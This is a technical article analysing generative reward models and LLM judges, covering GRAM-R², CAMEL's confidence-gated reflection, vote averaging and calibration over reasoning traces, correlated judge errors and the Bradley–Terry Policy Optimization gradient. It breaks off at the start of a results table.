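Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, trained GRAM's successor to write a rationale before its label. Rationales are expensive to collect, so they trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 to justify a given label, and used it to write rationales for a million labelled pairs. GRAM-R² then labelled new pairs over three rounds. In each round, the team kept the 500,000 labels to which the model assigned the highest confidence and added rationales for them.

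This recipe should push the verdict token's probability towards 0 or 1, because the rationales always agree with the label, as HelpSteer3's human explanations do, and the confidence filter removes the pairs for which a graded probability would be most useful.

What GRAM-R² uses as a score depends on the task. For best-of-N selection it uses no probability. It compares the current best response with the next candidate, keeps the winner of the written verdict, and moves on. For reinforcement learning, the reward is the probability that the response beats the policy's greedy one, as in GRAM:

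$$r(x, y) = \pi_\phi(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward formula doesn't include a rationale, although the training loss predicts the label only after one. The paper may have left the rationale out of the notation, in which case the reward is a token probability read after a reasoning trace and probably saturates. If the model instead skipped the rationale during policy training, it had to assign a probability to "A" at a point where it had been trained to start explaining.

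GRAM-R², the reasoning version of GRAM, scored 85.7% with 8 billion parameters on RM-Bench, which tests fine distinctions between responses. A generative model trained on the same labelled pairs without rationales scored 79.2%. The gain was 8.7 points in maths and 1.2 in chat. GRAM-R² also had extra data from self-training, so the rationales may not account for the whole gain. The policy trained with GRAM-R² reached a win rate of 15.62%, compared with 11.62% for the policy trained with that baseline and 12.17% for one trained with a version of GRAM built on Qwen3-8B. These results show that a policy can improve with this reward, but we can't tell whether saturation limited the improvement without knowing which probability the runs used.

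### How CAMEL decides when to reason

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measure confidence by the absolute log-odds of the first verdict token:

$$c(x) = \left|\ln\frac{P(\text{A} \mid x)}{P(\text{B} \mid x)}\right|$$

They first tested this measure with Qwen3-14B on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety, maths and code. Wrong verdicts clustered at low confidence, correct ones extended further into high confidence, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence. Six other models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B, showed the same overall trend.

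In Qi and colleagues' tests on public datasets, by contrast, a judge's confidence after a written analysis was useless or misleading as a guide to whether its verdict was right. The models and tasks differ, but one would expect this contrast if the first token reflects the model's uncertainty and the token after a reasoning trace doesn't.

CAMEL accepts the first verdict if $c(x)$ is at least 5. This threshold is very high, since log-odds of 5 correspond to a probability of 0.993. Below it, the model writes a reflection and then gives a final verdict.

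Training starts with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B on the preferred labels, followed by one pass of GRPO. The final verdict earns a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the first verdict earns no reward. To stop the reflection from repeating the first verdict, Zhu and colleagues use each pair twice, once with the first verdict forced to "A" and once with it forced to "B". They call this augmentation crucial, but the evidence is thin. A model trained without it, but with twice as many samples per pair, averaged 82.7% over three benchmarks when it always reflected, compared with 82.9% for CAMEL.

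The next table gives the first verdict's error rate on either side of the threshold.

| Benchmark | Pairs above threshold | Error rate above | Error rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

The threshold works well on RewardBench, where it sends a third of the pairs to reflection and catches about three-quarters of the errors. On JudgeBench it sends two-thirds of the pairs and catches just under four-fifths of the errors, which is not much better than choosing pairs at random. Verdicts above the threshold are wrong 3% of the time on RewardBench and 23% on JudgeBench. If the probabilities were calibrated, verdicts above 0.993 would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

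### Accuracy and cost

Reflecting on every pair gives CAMEL's headline accuracy of 82.9%, which compares with 79.7% for the best earlier model in the paper, a discriminative one with 70 billion parameters. Reflecting only below the threshold gives 81.1%, and never reflecting gives 76.8%. Raising the threshold buys accuracy with tokens:

| Benchmark and threshold | Pairs sent to reflection | Accuracy | Tokens per pair |
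|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 3 | 10.2% | 93.5% | 105 |
| RewardBench, 5 | 32.7% | 94.2% | 298 |
| RewardBench, 7 | 74.2% | 94.3% | 560 |
| RM-Bench, 3 | 16.7% | 81.3% | 219 |
| RM-Bench, 5 | 41.3% | 84.9% | 505 |
| RM-Bench, 7 | 76.1% | 87.2% | 784 |
| JudgeBench, 3 | 34.4% | 65.6% | 610 |
| JudgeBench, 5 | 66.1% | 67.1% | 1,114 |
| JudgeBench, 7 | 89.8% | 66.0% | 1,459 |

The paper's main results at a threshold of 5 are 92.4%, 81.9% and 69.1%, possibly because they average over categories instead of pairs. For comparison, RM-R1-DeepSeek, a 32-billion-parameter judge that always reasons, wrote about 900 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

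Token use falls by less than the share of pairs that skip reflection, because the least certain pairs also get the longest reflections. On RewardBench, a reflection averages about 1,020 tokens at a threshold of 3 and 750 at a threshold of 7.

The table also gives the most direct evidence on saturation before reasoning. A threshold of 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.953, and 89.8% of RewardBench pairs exceed it, which means their first-token probability is above 0.95 or below 0.05 before the model writes any analysis. These probabilities are at least as concentrated as the HelpSteer3 verdicts, 88% of which lay in the outermost fifth of the scale after a trace. The formats and data differ, and many RewardBench pairs are easy, but reading the token early doesn't guarantee a spread-out probability.

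CAMEL gets useful information from this token because it works with the log-odds. On RewardBench, 25.8% of pairs have log-odds above 7, 41.5% between 5 and 7, and 22.5% between 3 and 5. As probabilities, these all fall between 0.95 and 1. A developer who wanted a graded reward from such a model would therefore do better to use the log-odds than the probability, at least against a fixed reference. GRAM's smoothing would remove this advantage, because a model that fitted its smoothed targets would rarely have log-odds above 2.2. No pair would then pass CAMEL's threshold, and all of them would go to reflection.

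### What the first token misses

CAMEL's first token sometimes gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. One JudgeBench pair has two solutions to a problem about the solubility of iron(III) hydroxide. Both correctly reach $27s^4 = 1.6 \times 10^{-39}$ and differ only in the fourth root. CAMEL's first verdict chose the wrong solution with log-odds of 7.5, a probability of 0.9994. When Zhu and colleagues forced it to reflect, it redid the calculation and changed its verdict. In normal use, CAMEL would have kept the wrong verdict without reflecting, because its confidence was above the threshold.

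Forced reflection also fixed 385 of the 877 confident errors on RM-Bench, but only 10 of 61 on RewardBench and 8 of 48 on JudgeBench. These counts leave out correct verdicts that reflection would have made wrong. On JudgeBench, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 lowered accuracy by about a point.

How much accuracy a model loses by judging from its first token, without reasoning, depends on how it was trained. On RM-Bench, CAMEL's first verdicts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% when it always reflected. The comparison model trained with GRPO to give a single verdict scored 83.5% without reflecting, so most of CAMEL's gap may come from not rewarding the first verdict during training. On JudgeBench, however, reflection raised the comparison model's score from 62.9% to 74.2%, so that benchmark's hard, checkable questions seem to require reasoning.

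The extra accuracy from rewarding the first verdict could come with less graded confidence, because an all-or-nothing reward favours a probability of 0 or 1. CAMEL's training didn't reward the first verdict, and its confidence was lower afterwards. Zhu and colleagues don't show how the comparison model's confidence changed, which would be more useful to know.

Confidence about which response is better is also different from how much better it is. A proof with one wrong sign is much worse than the correct version, but a judge that hasn't checked the algebra will be unsure which is which. A slight difference in tone may be obvious but hardly matter. CAMEL's tests relate confidence to the chance of being right, but don't show whether higher log-odds mean a larger difference in quality. It isn't clear that reading the preference before reasoning is better even for training a policy, since the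 RRC runs without reasoning gained a point with one reward model and lost slightly less than a point with another.

### The score after reflection

After reflection, CAMEL outputs only a label for its choice. Zhu and colleagues write the final verdict's probability as $P(v_1 \mid x, J)$, where $J$ is the reflection, but the algorithm discards this probability. They tested CAMEL on pairs of responses, where a label is enough, and don't report how the final probabilities are distributed.

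The final token's probabilities probably saturate, because the token follows a written analysis and GRPO training gave it an all-or-nothing reward. A graded score would then be available only for pairs that passed the threshold, where it is least needed.

Using the two kinds of probability together would cause another problem, because they come from different procedures and aren't on a common scale. Suppose CAMEL compares each response with the same reference. Response 1 wins with a first-token probability of 0.995 and passes the threshold. Response 2 starts at 0.70, goes to reflection and ends at 0.999. Best-of-N would pick response 2 by a margin of 0.004.

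One could mix the probabilities from before and after reasoning for every pair. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) does this in models that choose between options, and including the early probability lowered accuracy. On pairs of decisions, its 9-billion-parameter model scored 56.6% when the two probabilities had equal weight, 59.9% when the later one had three-quarters of the weight, and 61.5% when only the later one was used. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 22.3%, so its early probability was much less accurate than CAMEL's. A mixture could still have better resolution, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

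Two other systems keep CAMEL's plan but change the test for when to reason. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also predicts the preference in its first token, then uses a rule based on two measures of confidence to decide whether to reason. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs the model several times in parallel and reasons at length when the runs don't converge. This could catch uncertainty that a single token doesn't reveal, but it requires several runs even for easy pairs.

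## Sampling several verdicts and combining them

GRAM and CAMEL look for a graded preference before reasoning starts. Another approach is to have the judge reason several times and combine its verdicts. If saturation has only moved the judge's uncertainty from the verdict token to which reasoning trace it generates, sampling several traces should recover that uncertainty.

### From two values to many

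Zhang and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" over several reasoning traces in 2024, because a single trace may contain a mistake. Intermediate scores were a by-product. If every reading is 0.98 or 0.02, and $j$ of the $k$ traces are favourable, the average is

$$\bar r = 0.02 + 0.96\,\frac{j}{k}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, k$$

This has $k+1$ possible values. Four traces allow 0.02, 0.26, 0.50, 0.74 and 0.98, and 32 traces allow 33 values spaced 0.03 apart.

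Zhang and colleagues' examples seem to lie on such a grid. In one, a candidate solution divides 90 minutes of editing by 7.5 hours of work and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. Its averaged score is 0.2498, and 8/32 is 0.25. The faulty algebra solution that scored 0.438 is equally close to 14/32, which is 0.4375. The individual readings were therefore almost certainly very close to 0 or 1, with 8 traces accepting the first wrong answer and 14 accepting the second. These are only two examples, but in both, averaging turned saturated readings into an intermediate score.

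On grade-school maths, averaging over two reasoning traces was enough to beat a single greedy trace for verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. These are old models, and the maths answers are either right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that averaging helps verifiers grade finer differences.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, add up written scores instead of averaging probabilities. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. It writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses and gives each one a whole number from 1 to 10. They call this pointwise because every response gets its own score, but the model usually reads all the responses together. The final score of response $i$ is the sum over $k$ runs:

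$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

One run allows 10 scores, while summing the scores from $k$ runs allows $9k+1$ totals, which is 73 for eight runs and 289 for 32. Two responses that both usually get a 7 might total 57 and 59 over eight runs because the second gets an 8 more often. GRPO would treat the sum and the mean identically.

DeepSeek-GRM's overall accuracy on four preference benchmarks rose from 67.9% with one sampled run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. A single greedy run scored 69.9%, so most of the gain from one sample to eight only recovered accuracy lost to random sampling. Eight samples beat the greedy run by 0.7 points, and 32 beat it by 1.1.

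For sampling to help, the scores must also vary between runs. Liu and colleagues tested a model that writes a critique and then scores the response with a numerical output layer. Combining eight runs improved it by only 0.3 points, which they attribute to scores that barely moved even when the critiques changed a lot.

### How many traces a small difference needs

If traces are independent, the standard error of their average falls with the square root of $k$, so halving the error takes four times as many traces. Consider again the two responses whose traces end favourably 70% and 60% of the time, with readings of 0.98 or 0.02. Their true averages are 0.692 and 0.596, a gap of 0.096. The variance of one reading is $0.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \approx 0.194$ for the first response and $0.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.221$ for the second. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

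$$0.096 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.194 + 0.221}{k}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \approx 180$$

Smaller samples often get the order wrong. The last column counts a tie as half right and, beyond one trace, uses a normal approximation.

| Traces per response | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.228 | 66% |
| 32 | 0.114 | 80% |
| 180 | 0.048 | 98% |

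Sampling 180 traces for each of eight responses takes 1,440 traces. At about 350 tokens per trace, the length of J1's pointwise traces, the judge would generate half a million tokens to score one prompt. Large differences require far fewer traces. If the traces for two responses were favourable 70% and 30% of the time, 11 per response would meet the same standard.

Reading the verdict token's probability saves few traces once the trace has determined the verdict. Sampling "Yes" or "No" after each trace and counting the votes would raise the result of the same calculation from 180 traces to 197. Liu and colleagues also found a small difference with eight samples, where a pairwise judge scored 67.6% when they counted its votes and 68.1% when they used its token probabilities.

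Reinforcement learning may not need a two-standard-error gap on every pair. The noise from trace sampling is independent from one prompt to the next, so some of it cancels when the algorithm averages updates over many prompts. With a fixed budget, it may be better to judge more prompts with a few traces each. Best-of-N doesn't benefit from this averaging, because it makes one choice per prompt and the user gets the chosen response.

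Liu and colleagues point out that eight runs in parallel take little longer than one. The eight runs still use eight times the compute. Liu and colleagues also say that inefficiency inhibits the large-scale use of generative reward models in reinforcement learning. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the combined scores. The section on ranking-based rewards covers a policy-training experiment with a soft-aggregation baseline.

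### A model of wins, losses and ties

How votes are combined matters more when there are only a few. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, later presented at ICML 2026), Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues have a judge compare two responses $n$ times, half in each order of presentation. After each reasoning trace, the judge votes for the first response, the second or a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues ignore the verdict token's probability because, citing Wang, Zhang and Choi, they find it sharply peaked once the trace is complete.

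A majority vote treats 7–5 and 12–0 as the same result. It also makes poor use of ties, which can indicate that two responses are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports this pattern in human votes on *Chatbot Arena*, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for pairs with nearly equal win rates.

Dadkhahi and colleagues reduce the votes to two numbers. Let $c^+$ be the votes for the first response, $c^-$ the votes for the second and $c^0$ the ties. Then

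$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c^+ + 1}{c^- + 1}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{c^0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The first number, $s$, shows which response leads and by how much. The second, $t$, rises towards 0 as the share of ties grows, so a very negative $t$ means few verdicts were ties. Adding 1 to each count prevents infinite values when a count is zero.

These numbers enter a version of Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Davidson made the weight of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two sides' strengths. After rescaling, the probabilities of a win for the first response, a tie and a win for the second add up to 1 and are in the ratio

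$$p(+1) : p(0) : p(-1) \;=\; e^{u} : e^{\eta} : e^{-u}$$

with $u = \beta s$ and $\eta = \eta_0 + \gamma t$. The three fitted parameters are $\beta$, which sets how much a lead counts, $\eta_0$, which sets how common ties are, and $\gamma$, which sets how much the judge's own tie votes count.

The final label is the one with the lowest expected absolute error, with the labels coded as −1, 0 and +1. Naming the wrong winner is an error of 2, and confusing a win with a tie is an error of 1. Minimizing the expected error therefore means naming a winner if its probability exceeds one half and calling a tie otherwise.

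To fit the parameters, Dadkhahi and colleagues use 5% of each test set, between about 25 and 90 labelled pairs. Minimising the absolute error directly would be difficult, because it changes only when a label flips. They instead minimise a smooth score based on cumulative probabilities:

$$\left(p(-1) - \mathbb{1}[y=-1]\right)^2 + \left(p(-1) + p(0) - \mathbb{1}[y \le 0]\right)^2$$

If the first response is truly better, the penalty is 1 for putting all the probability on a tie and 2 for putting it all on the second response, so the score also penalises a reversed verdict more than a mistaken tie.

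The same votes can lead to different labels on different tasks. With the average parameters fitted for Chinese-to-English translation, a 7–5 vote with no ties gives a 53% chance that the first response is better, so it wins. With the average parameters for maths, the same vote gives an 83% chance that the responses are tied. Even an 11–1 vote counts as a tie in maths, and only 12–0 produces a winner.

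### Results against voting

The translation tests use the majority of six human ratings as the correct label. The other six tests come from RewardBench 2, which marks responses as accepted or rejected. Dadkhahi and colleagues treat a pair as a tie if both responses have the same mark. The table gives the mean absolute error (lower is better) with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The last column, calculated from the label counts, gives the error from calling every pair a tie.

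| Task | Calibrated, 4 votes | Calibrated, 12 votes | Majority, 12 votes | Soft self-consistency, 12 votes | Confidence-weighted, 12 votes | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.648 | 0.673 | 0.652 | 0.763 |
| Chinese–English | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.527 | 0.560 | 0.524 | 0.817 |
| Factuality | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.647 | 0.711 | 0.670 | 0.467 |
| Focus | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.403 | 0.370 | 0.415 | 0.505 |
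| Maths | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.384 | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.502 |
| Precise instructions | 0.451 | 0.414 | 0.552 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| Safety | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.502 |
| Ties | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.158 | 0.177 | 0.165 | 0.284 |

The calibrated method has the lowest error on every task, and four calibrated votes beat twelve votes combined in any of the other ways shown. It had the same advantage over majority voting on RewardBench 2 with two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B. On most tasks, the improvement levelled off at about 12 votes.

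Part of this advantage comes from learning how often to predict a tie. On factuality, 53% of the correct labels are ties, but the majority vote produced a tie on only about 6% of pairs. Its accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 53.3% for always answering "tie" and 56.6% for the calibrated method. On maths, focus and safety, the calibrated method beats the constant guess by a wide margin, so the votes there carry information about which pairs differ.

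Majority voting got worse on all six RewardBench 2 tasks when the number of votes rose from 4 to 12. This is likely because even splits become rarer with more votes, so majority voting produces a winner more often on pairs labelled as ties.

The comparison favours the calibrated method because the voting baselines use no labelled pairs. A simple baseline would call a tie unless one response leads by a minimum number of votes, chosen using the same labelled 5%. Without it, it's hard to tell how much the Davidson model adds. The study also doesn't test a plain average of verdict probabilities. Soft self-consistency instead takes the minimum, mean or product of the confidence scores within each category of vote, and the confidence-weighted method weights each vote by the probability of the whole generated text.

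The tests also don't measure fine resolution. The output has three values, and the RewardBench 2 labels count two rejected answers as tied even if one is nearly right and the other is nonsense. Fitting to those labels trains the model to ignore such differences. One could use $p(+1) - p(-1)$ as a graded reward, but Dadkhahi and colleagues don't test whether it grows with the margin between the two answers.

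The translation results have a firmer basis in human judgment. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared the judge with each of eight raters, using the majority verdict of the other raters as the correct answer. With two votes the judge beat four of the raters, and with twelve it beat seven, although two of those wins were by less than a point.

### Errors that the traces share

More traces bring the average closer to $\bar p$, the judge's own long-run average, which may be wrong. If $h$ is the share of people who would approve of a response, the expected squared error of an average over $k$ traces is

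$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar r_k - h)^2\right] = (\bar p - h)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}_t(p_t)}{k}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows. With $\bar p = 0.692$ and $h = 0.85$, the first term is 0.025. The second is 0.194 with one trace, about 0.024 with eight and 0.006 with 32, so most of the error beyond eight traces is bias.

DeepSeek-GRM shows how large the first term can be. On the checkable questions in PPE Correctness, its accuracy was 59.8% with one greedy run and 60.4% when the scores from 32 runs were summed. Accuracy rose to 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer. The model mostly lacked the knowledge or skill to check the answers, which extra samples didn't provide.

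Choosing among the critiques helped more than adding up all their scores. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model to estimate whether each critique had reached the right judgment. Keeping only the highest-rated of the 32 critiques raised accuracy on PPE Correctness to 65.2%, but lowered it from 69.7% to 65.2% on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Keeping the best 16 gave 63.2% on PPE Correctness and 70.3% on RMB. Using a single critique also limits the score to ten values again, so selection can reduce resolution while improving accuracy.

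Another way to describe shared errors is by how many independent votes a sample is worth. If the errors of $k$ voters have an average correlation $\rho$, the effective number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates $\rho$ for juries whose members all use the same model. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges recognise which response follows the instructions, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models. However many votes such a jury casts, they are worth less than 1.1 independent ones. For MiniMax models the correlation was between 0.664 and 0.706, which caps the value at about 1.5 votes.

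A correlation that high means the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on others. Its traces for the same item therefore agree, so their average stays near 0 or 1 and sampling restores hardly any resolution. LLMBar's pairs have a definite answer, though, so traces may disagree more on open-ended chat.

Using different models as judges reduces the correlation without removing it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.51 independent votes. In one of its examples, a result from 1,000 votes on 100 pairs looks statistically significant if each vote counts as independent ($z = 2.03$), but not if the test treats the ten votes on each pair as related ($z = 1.52$). A larger panel may not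 be more accurate. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on the same pairs of chatbot answers, and a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

Verdicts sampled with the candidates in the same order share any position bias, and splitting the votes evenly between the two orders is a simple remedy. In Dadkhahi and colleagues' English–German test, the error was about 0.58 with all twelve votes in either order and 0.552 with six in each.

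### Disagreement that people don't share

A judge's verdicts can also vary between traces for reasons unrelated to differences in human opinion. If the judge makes an arithmetic slip in three traces out of ten, a correct solution gets about 0.70, even though everyone who checks it would accept it. An essay whose tone divides readers might get 0.98 if the judge praises it in every trace. Averaging more traces makes both scores more precise but no closer to human opinion.

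The wording of the prompt can change the votes a great deal. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal, using three prompts for much the same comparison. The model labelled 12.4% of the pairs as ties with one prompt, 21.3% with another and 37.6% with the third.

The sampling temperature also affects the result, because it controls how much the traces vary. On the safety task, twelve votes gave an error of 0.303 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.285 at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the traces become nearly identical, and twelve votes provide little more information than one. The share of favourable traces therefore depends partly on the temperature the developer chooses.

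Calibration can correct an overall tendency to predict too many or too few ties. On Chinese–English translation, majority voting labeled about 49% of pairs as ties, compared with 18% in the human labels, and calibration lowered that share to about 33%. But the fitted model receives only the vote counts, so it gives two pairs with the same counts the same label, even if people agree about one and are divided about the other.

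The correction also depends on the task. Parameters fitted on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and parameters fitted on RewardBench 2's factuality task worked poorly on the benchmark's other five tasks. A reward model for general chat would therefore probably need human labels from several kinds of prompt, as well as several traces for every comparison.

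## Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization: training on the average over reasoning traces

Averaging several traces at inference does not change the judge. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) instead make the average part of training. They first posted the method in October 2025 as Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning and had renamed it Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) by the March 2026 revision.

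The judge sees one response at a time. A follow-up message asks it to evaluate the response, and it writes a reasoning trace. A second message asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this response good?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". The judge doesn't have to generate the verdict, so a badly formatted answer can't affect the score.

### A preference built from two averages

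A preference label records which response won, but not the reasoning behind the choice. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the trace as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the outcome but doesn't appear in the data, and average over it. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, let

$$p^{\pm} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y^{\pm}, t)\right]$$

The probability that the model assigns to the human choice is then a ratio of averages:

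$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model with the latent score $r = \ln p$. Feng and colleagues say that their set-up needs no additional modelling assumptions, but taking the logarithm of the probability is itself an assumption. One could use the log-odds instead, and the two choices behave very differently:

| Average "Yes" probabilities | Preference from the ratio | Preference from log-odds |
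|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The ratio distinguishes responses mainly at the low end, because 0.10 is ten times 0.01 while 0.99 is only 1.1 times 0.90. If both averages are above 0.5, the preference probability stays below two-thirds.

This changes what "Yes" means. Suppose 95% of people prefer an excellent answer to a good one. To match that preference, the excellent answer's average must be 19 times the good one's, so the good answer can't average more than about 0.05. Training therefore teaches the judge to say "No" when asked whether a good answer is good. The overall level isn't fixed either, since averages of 0.8 and 0.2 fit exactly as well as 0.08 and 0.02.

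The likelihood also depends only on the averages. Uncertainty at the verdict token and disagreement between traces fit the labels equally well if they give the same average, so the objective does not discourage saturation. It can, at least in principle, teach the judge how often to write a favourable trace.

### The gradient

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood:

$$\ell = -\ln p^+ + \ln(p^+ + p^-)$$

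Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient directly from sampled traces because Jensen's inequality, the usual tool for the logarithm of an average, doesn't give the bound they would need. Maximising a bound in place of the log-likelihood is safe only if it is a lower bound on $\ln p^+ - \ln(p^+ + p^-)$. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the first term, but the minus sign turns its bound on the second into an upper one.

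Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla \ell = -\frac{\nabla p^+}{p^+} + \frac{\nabla p^+ + \nabla p^-}{p^+ + p^-}$$

Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, the terms combine into

$$\nabla \ell = -\underbrace{\frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}}_{m}\left(\nabla \ln p^+ - \nabla \ln p^-\right)$$

The factor $m$, the misalignment weight, is the probability the model gives to the wrong order. If the preferred response averages 0.8 and the other averages 0.2, $m$ is 0.2. If the judge has the pair backwards, $m$ is 0.8 and the update is four times as large. The paper's formula for estimating $m$ has $p^+$ in the numerator, which must be a misprint. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has the same factor, $1 - \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, so discriminative reward models already train this way.

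The remaining problem is $\nabla \ln p$, because $p$ is an average over traces. An update can change both which traces the judge writes and how it answers after each one. With $p_t$ for the token probability after trace $t$ and $\pi(t \mid x, y)$ for the probability of writing that trace,

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_t\left[p_t\left(\nabla \ln p_t + \nabla \ln \pi(t \mid x, y)\right)\right]$$

Dividing by $p$ and estimating both averages from the same $n$ traces gives

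$$\nabla \ln p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(\nabla \ln p_i + \nabla \ln \pi(t_i \mid x, y)\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j}$$

These self-normalised trace weights always add up to 1. For the preferred response, training makes the heavily weighted traces more likely and raises the probability of "Yes" after them. For the rejected response, it does the reverse.

### What saturation does to the weights

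Feng and colleagues sample four traces per response. If the token probabilities are saturated, the weights become almost all-or-nothing:

| Token probabilities | Trace weights |
|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 0.020, 0.002, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 |

Suppose the second row belongs to the preferred response and the third to the rejected one. The averages are 0.50 and 0.26, so the preference is 0.66 and the misalignment weight is 0.34. Each of the preferred response's favourable traces gets an upward push of 0.34 × 0.49 ≈ 0.17, the rejected response's one favourable trace gets a downward push of 0.34 × 0.94 ≈ 0.32, and the other five traces get almost no push.

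In the last row every trace is unfavourable, but one still gets 83% of the weight because its value of 0.020 is ten times the next. If that difference is noise, training reinforces a trace more or less at random. At the top of the scale, by contrast, values of 0.991 and 0.994 get nearly equal weights.

Saturation also slows learning at the verdict token. The derivative of $\ln p_i$ with respect to the logit gap is $1 - p_i$, so the total gradient at the token is $\sum p_i(1-p_i) / \sum p_j$. This is 0.5 for four readings of 0.5 and about 0.04 for the second row of the table. Once the token has saturated, the update mostly changes which traces the judge writes and does little to make the token less extreme.

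### How far four traces go

The estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of traces grows, but with few traces it is biased. Two papers on training models to solve problems with checkable answers give the size of the bias in the limiting case where every token probability is exactly 0 or 1. The weights then average over the successful traces only, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this average is unbiased for a truncated version of the log-likelihood, not for the log-likelihood itself. *SERA* (2026) gives the shrinkage for a version that subtracts the group's mean reward. If a trace succeeds with probability $p$, the expected gradient is the true one multiplied by

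$$1 - (1-p)^{n-1}$$

With four traces, this is 0.999 at $p = 0.9$, 0.875 at $p = 0.5$ and only 0.271 at $p = 0.1$. With 32 traces, it would be 0.96 at $p = 0.1$.

The shrinkage is worst when few traces are favourable, which is where the ratio likelihood distinguishes most between responses. If 10% of the preferred response's traces are favourable and 90% of the rejected one's are, the misalignment weight is high, at 0.9. But the expected push to raise the preferred response is about a quarter of its proper size, while the push to lower the rejected one is nearly full size. The judge would correct such mistakes mostly by lowering the rejected response's score.

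The implementation departs from the derivation in another way. Feng and colleagues update the traces with GRPO's formula, using the trace weights as rewards. As written, that formula ignores the scale of the rewards, so the self-normalisation has no effect. (The misalignment weight has to multiply the update after this step, or GRPO would cancel it too.)

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies tiny differences again. For readings of 0.991, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.994, the derived weights are all within 0.0004 of their mean of 0.25. For readings of 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.02, the weights differ from that mean by 0.24, roughly 600 times as much, yet GRPO gives both groups full-sized updates.

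Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes less weight than dividing by the mean. When one trace in four succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 with the standard deviation and 3 with the mean. When three succeed, each gets 0.58 with the standard deviation and 0.33 with the mean. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* divides by the mean and reports up to 20-fold gains over GRPO in test-time scaling efficiency. Its experiments used models solving maths problems, not judges, but the result suggests that BTPO might do better with the normalisation its own derivation calls for.

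### Accuracy on three datasets

Feng and colleagues trained four base models (Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama with 3 and 8 billion) separately on each of three datasets. The first is a sample of Anthropic's data on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. The second contains human experts' comparisons of answers to instructions, often in long conversations (14,407 training pairs and 784 test pairs). The third has pairs of solutions to maths problems (16,252 and 841). At test time, the judge wrote one trace per response by greedy decoding.

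These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Bradley–Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
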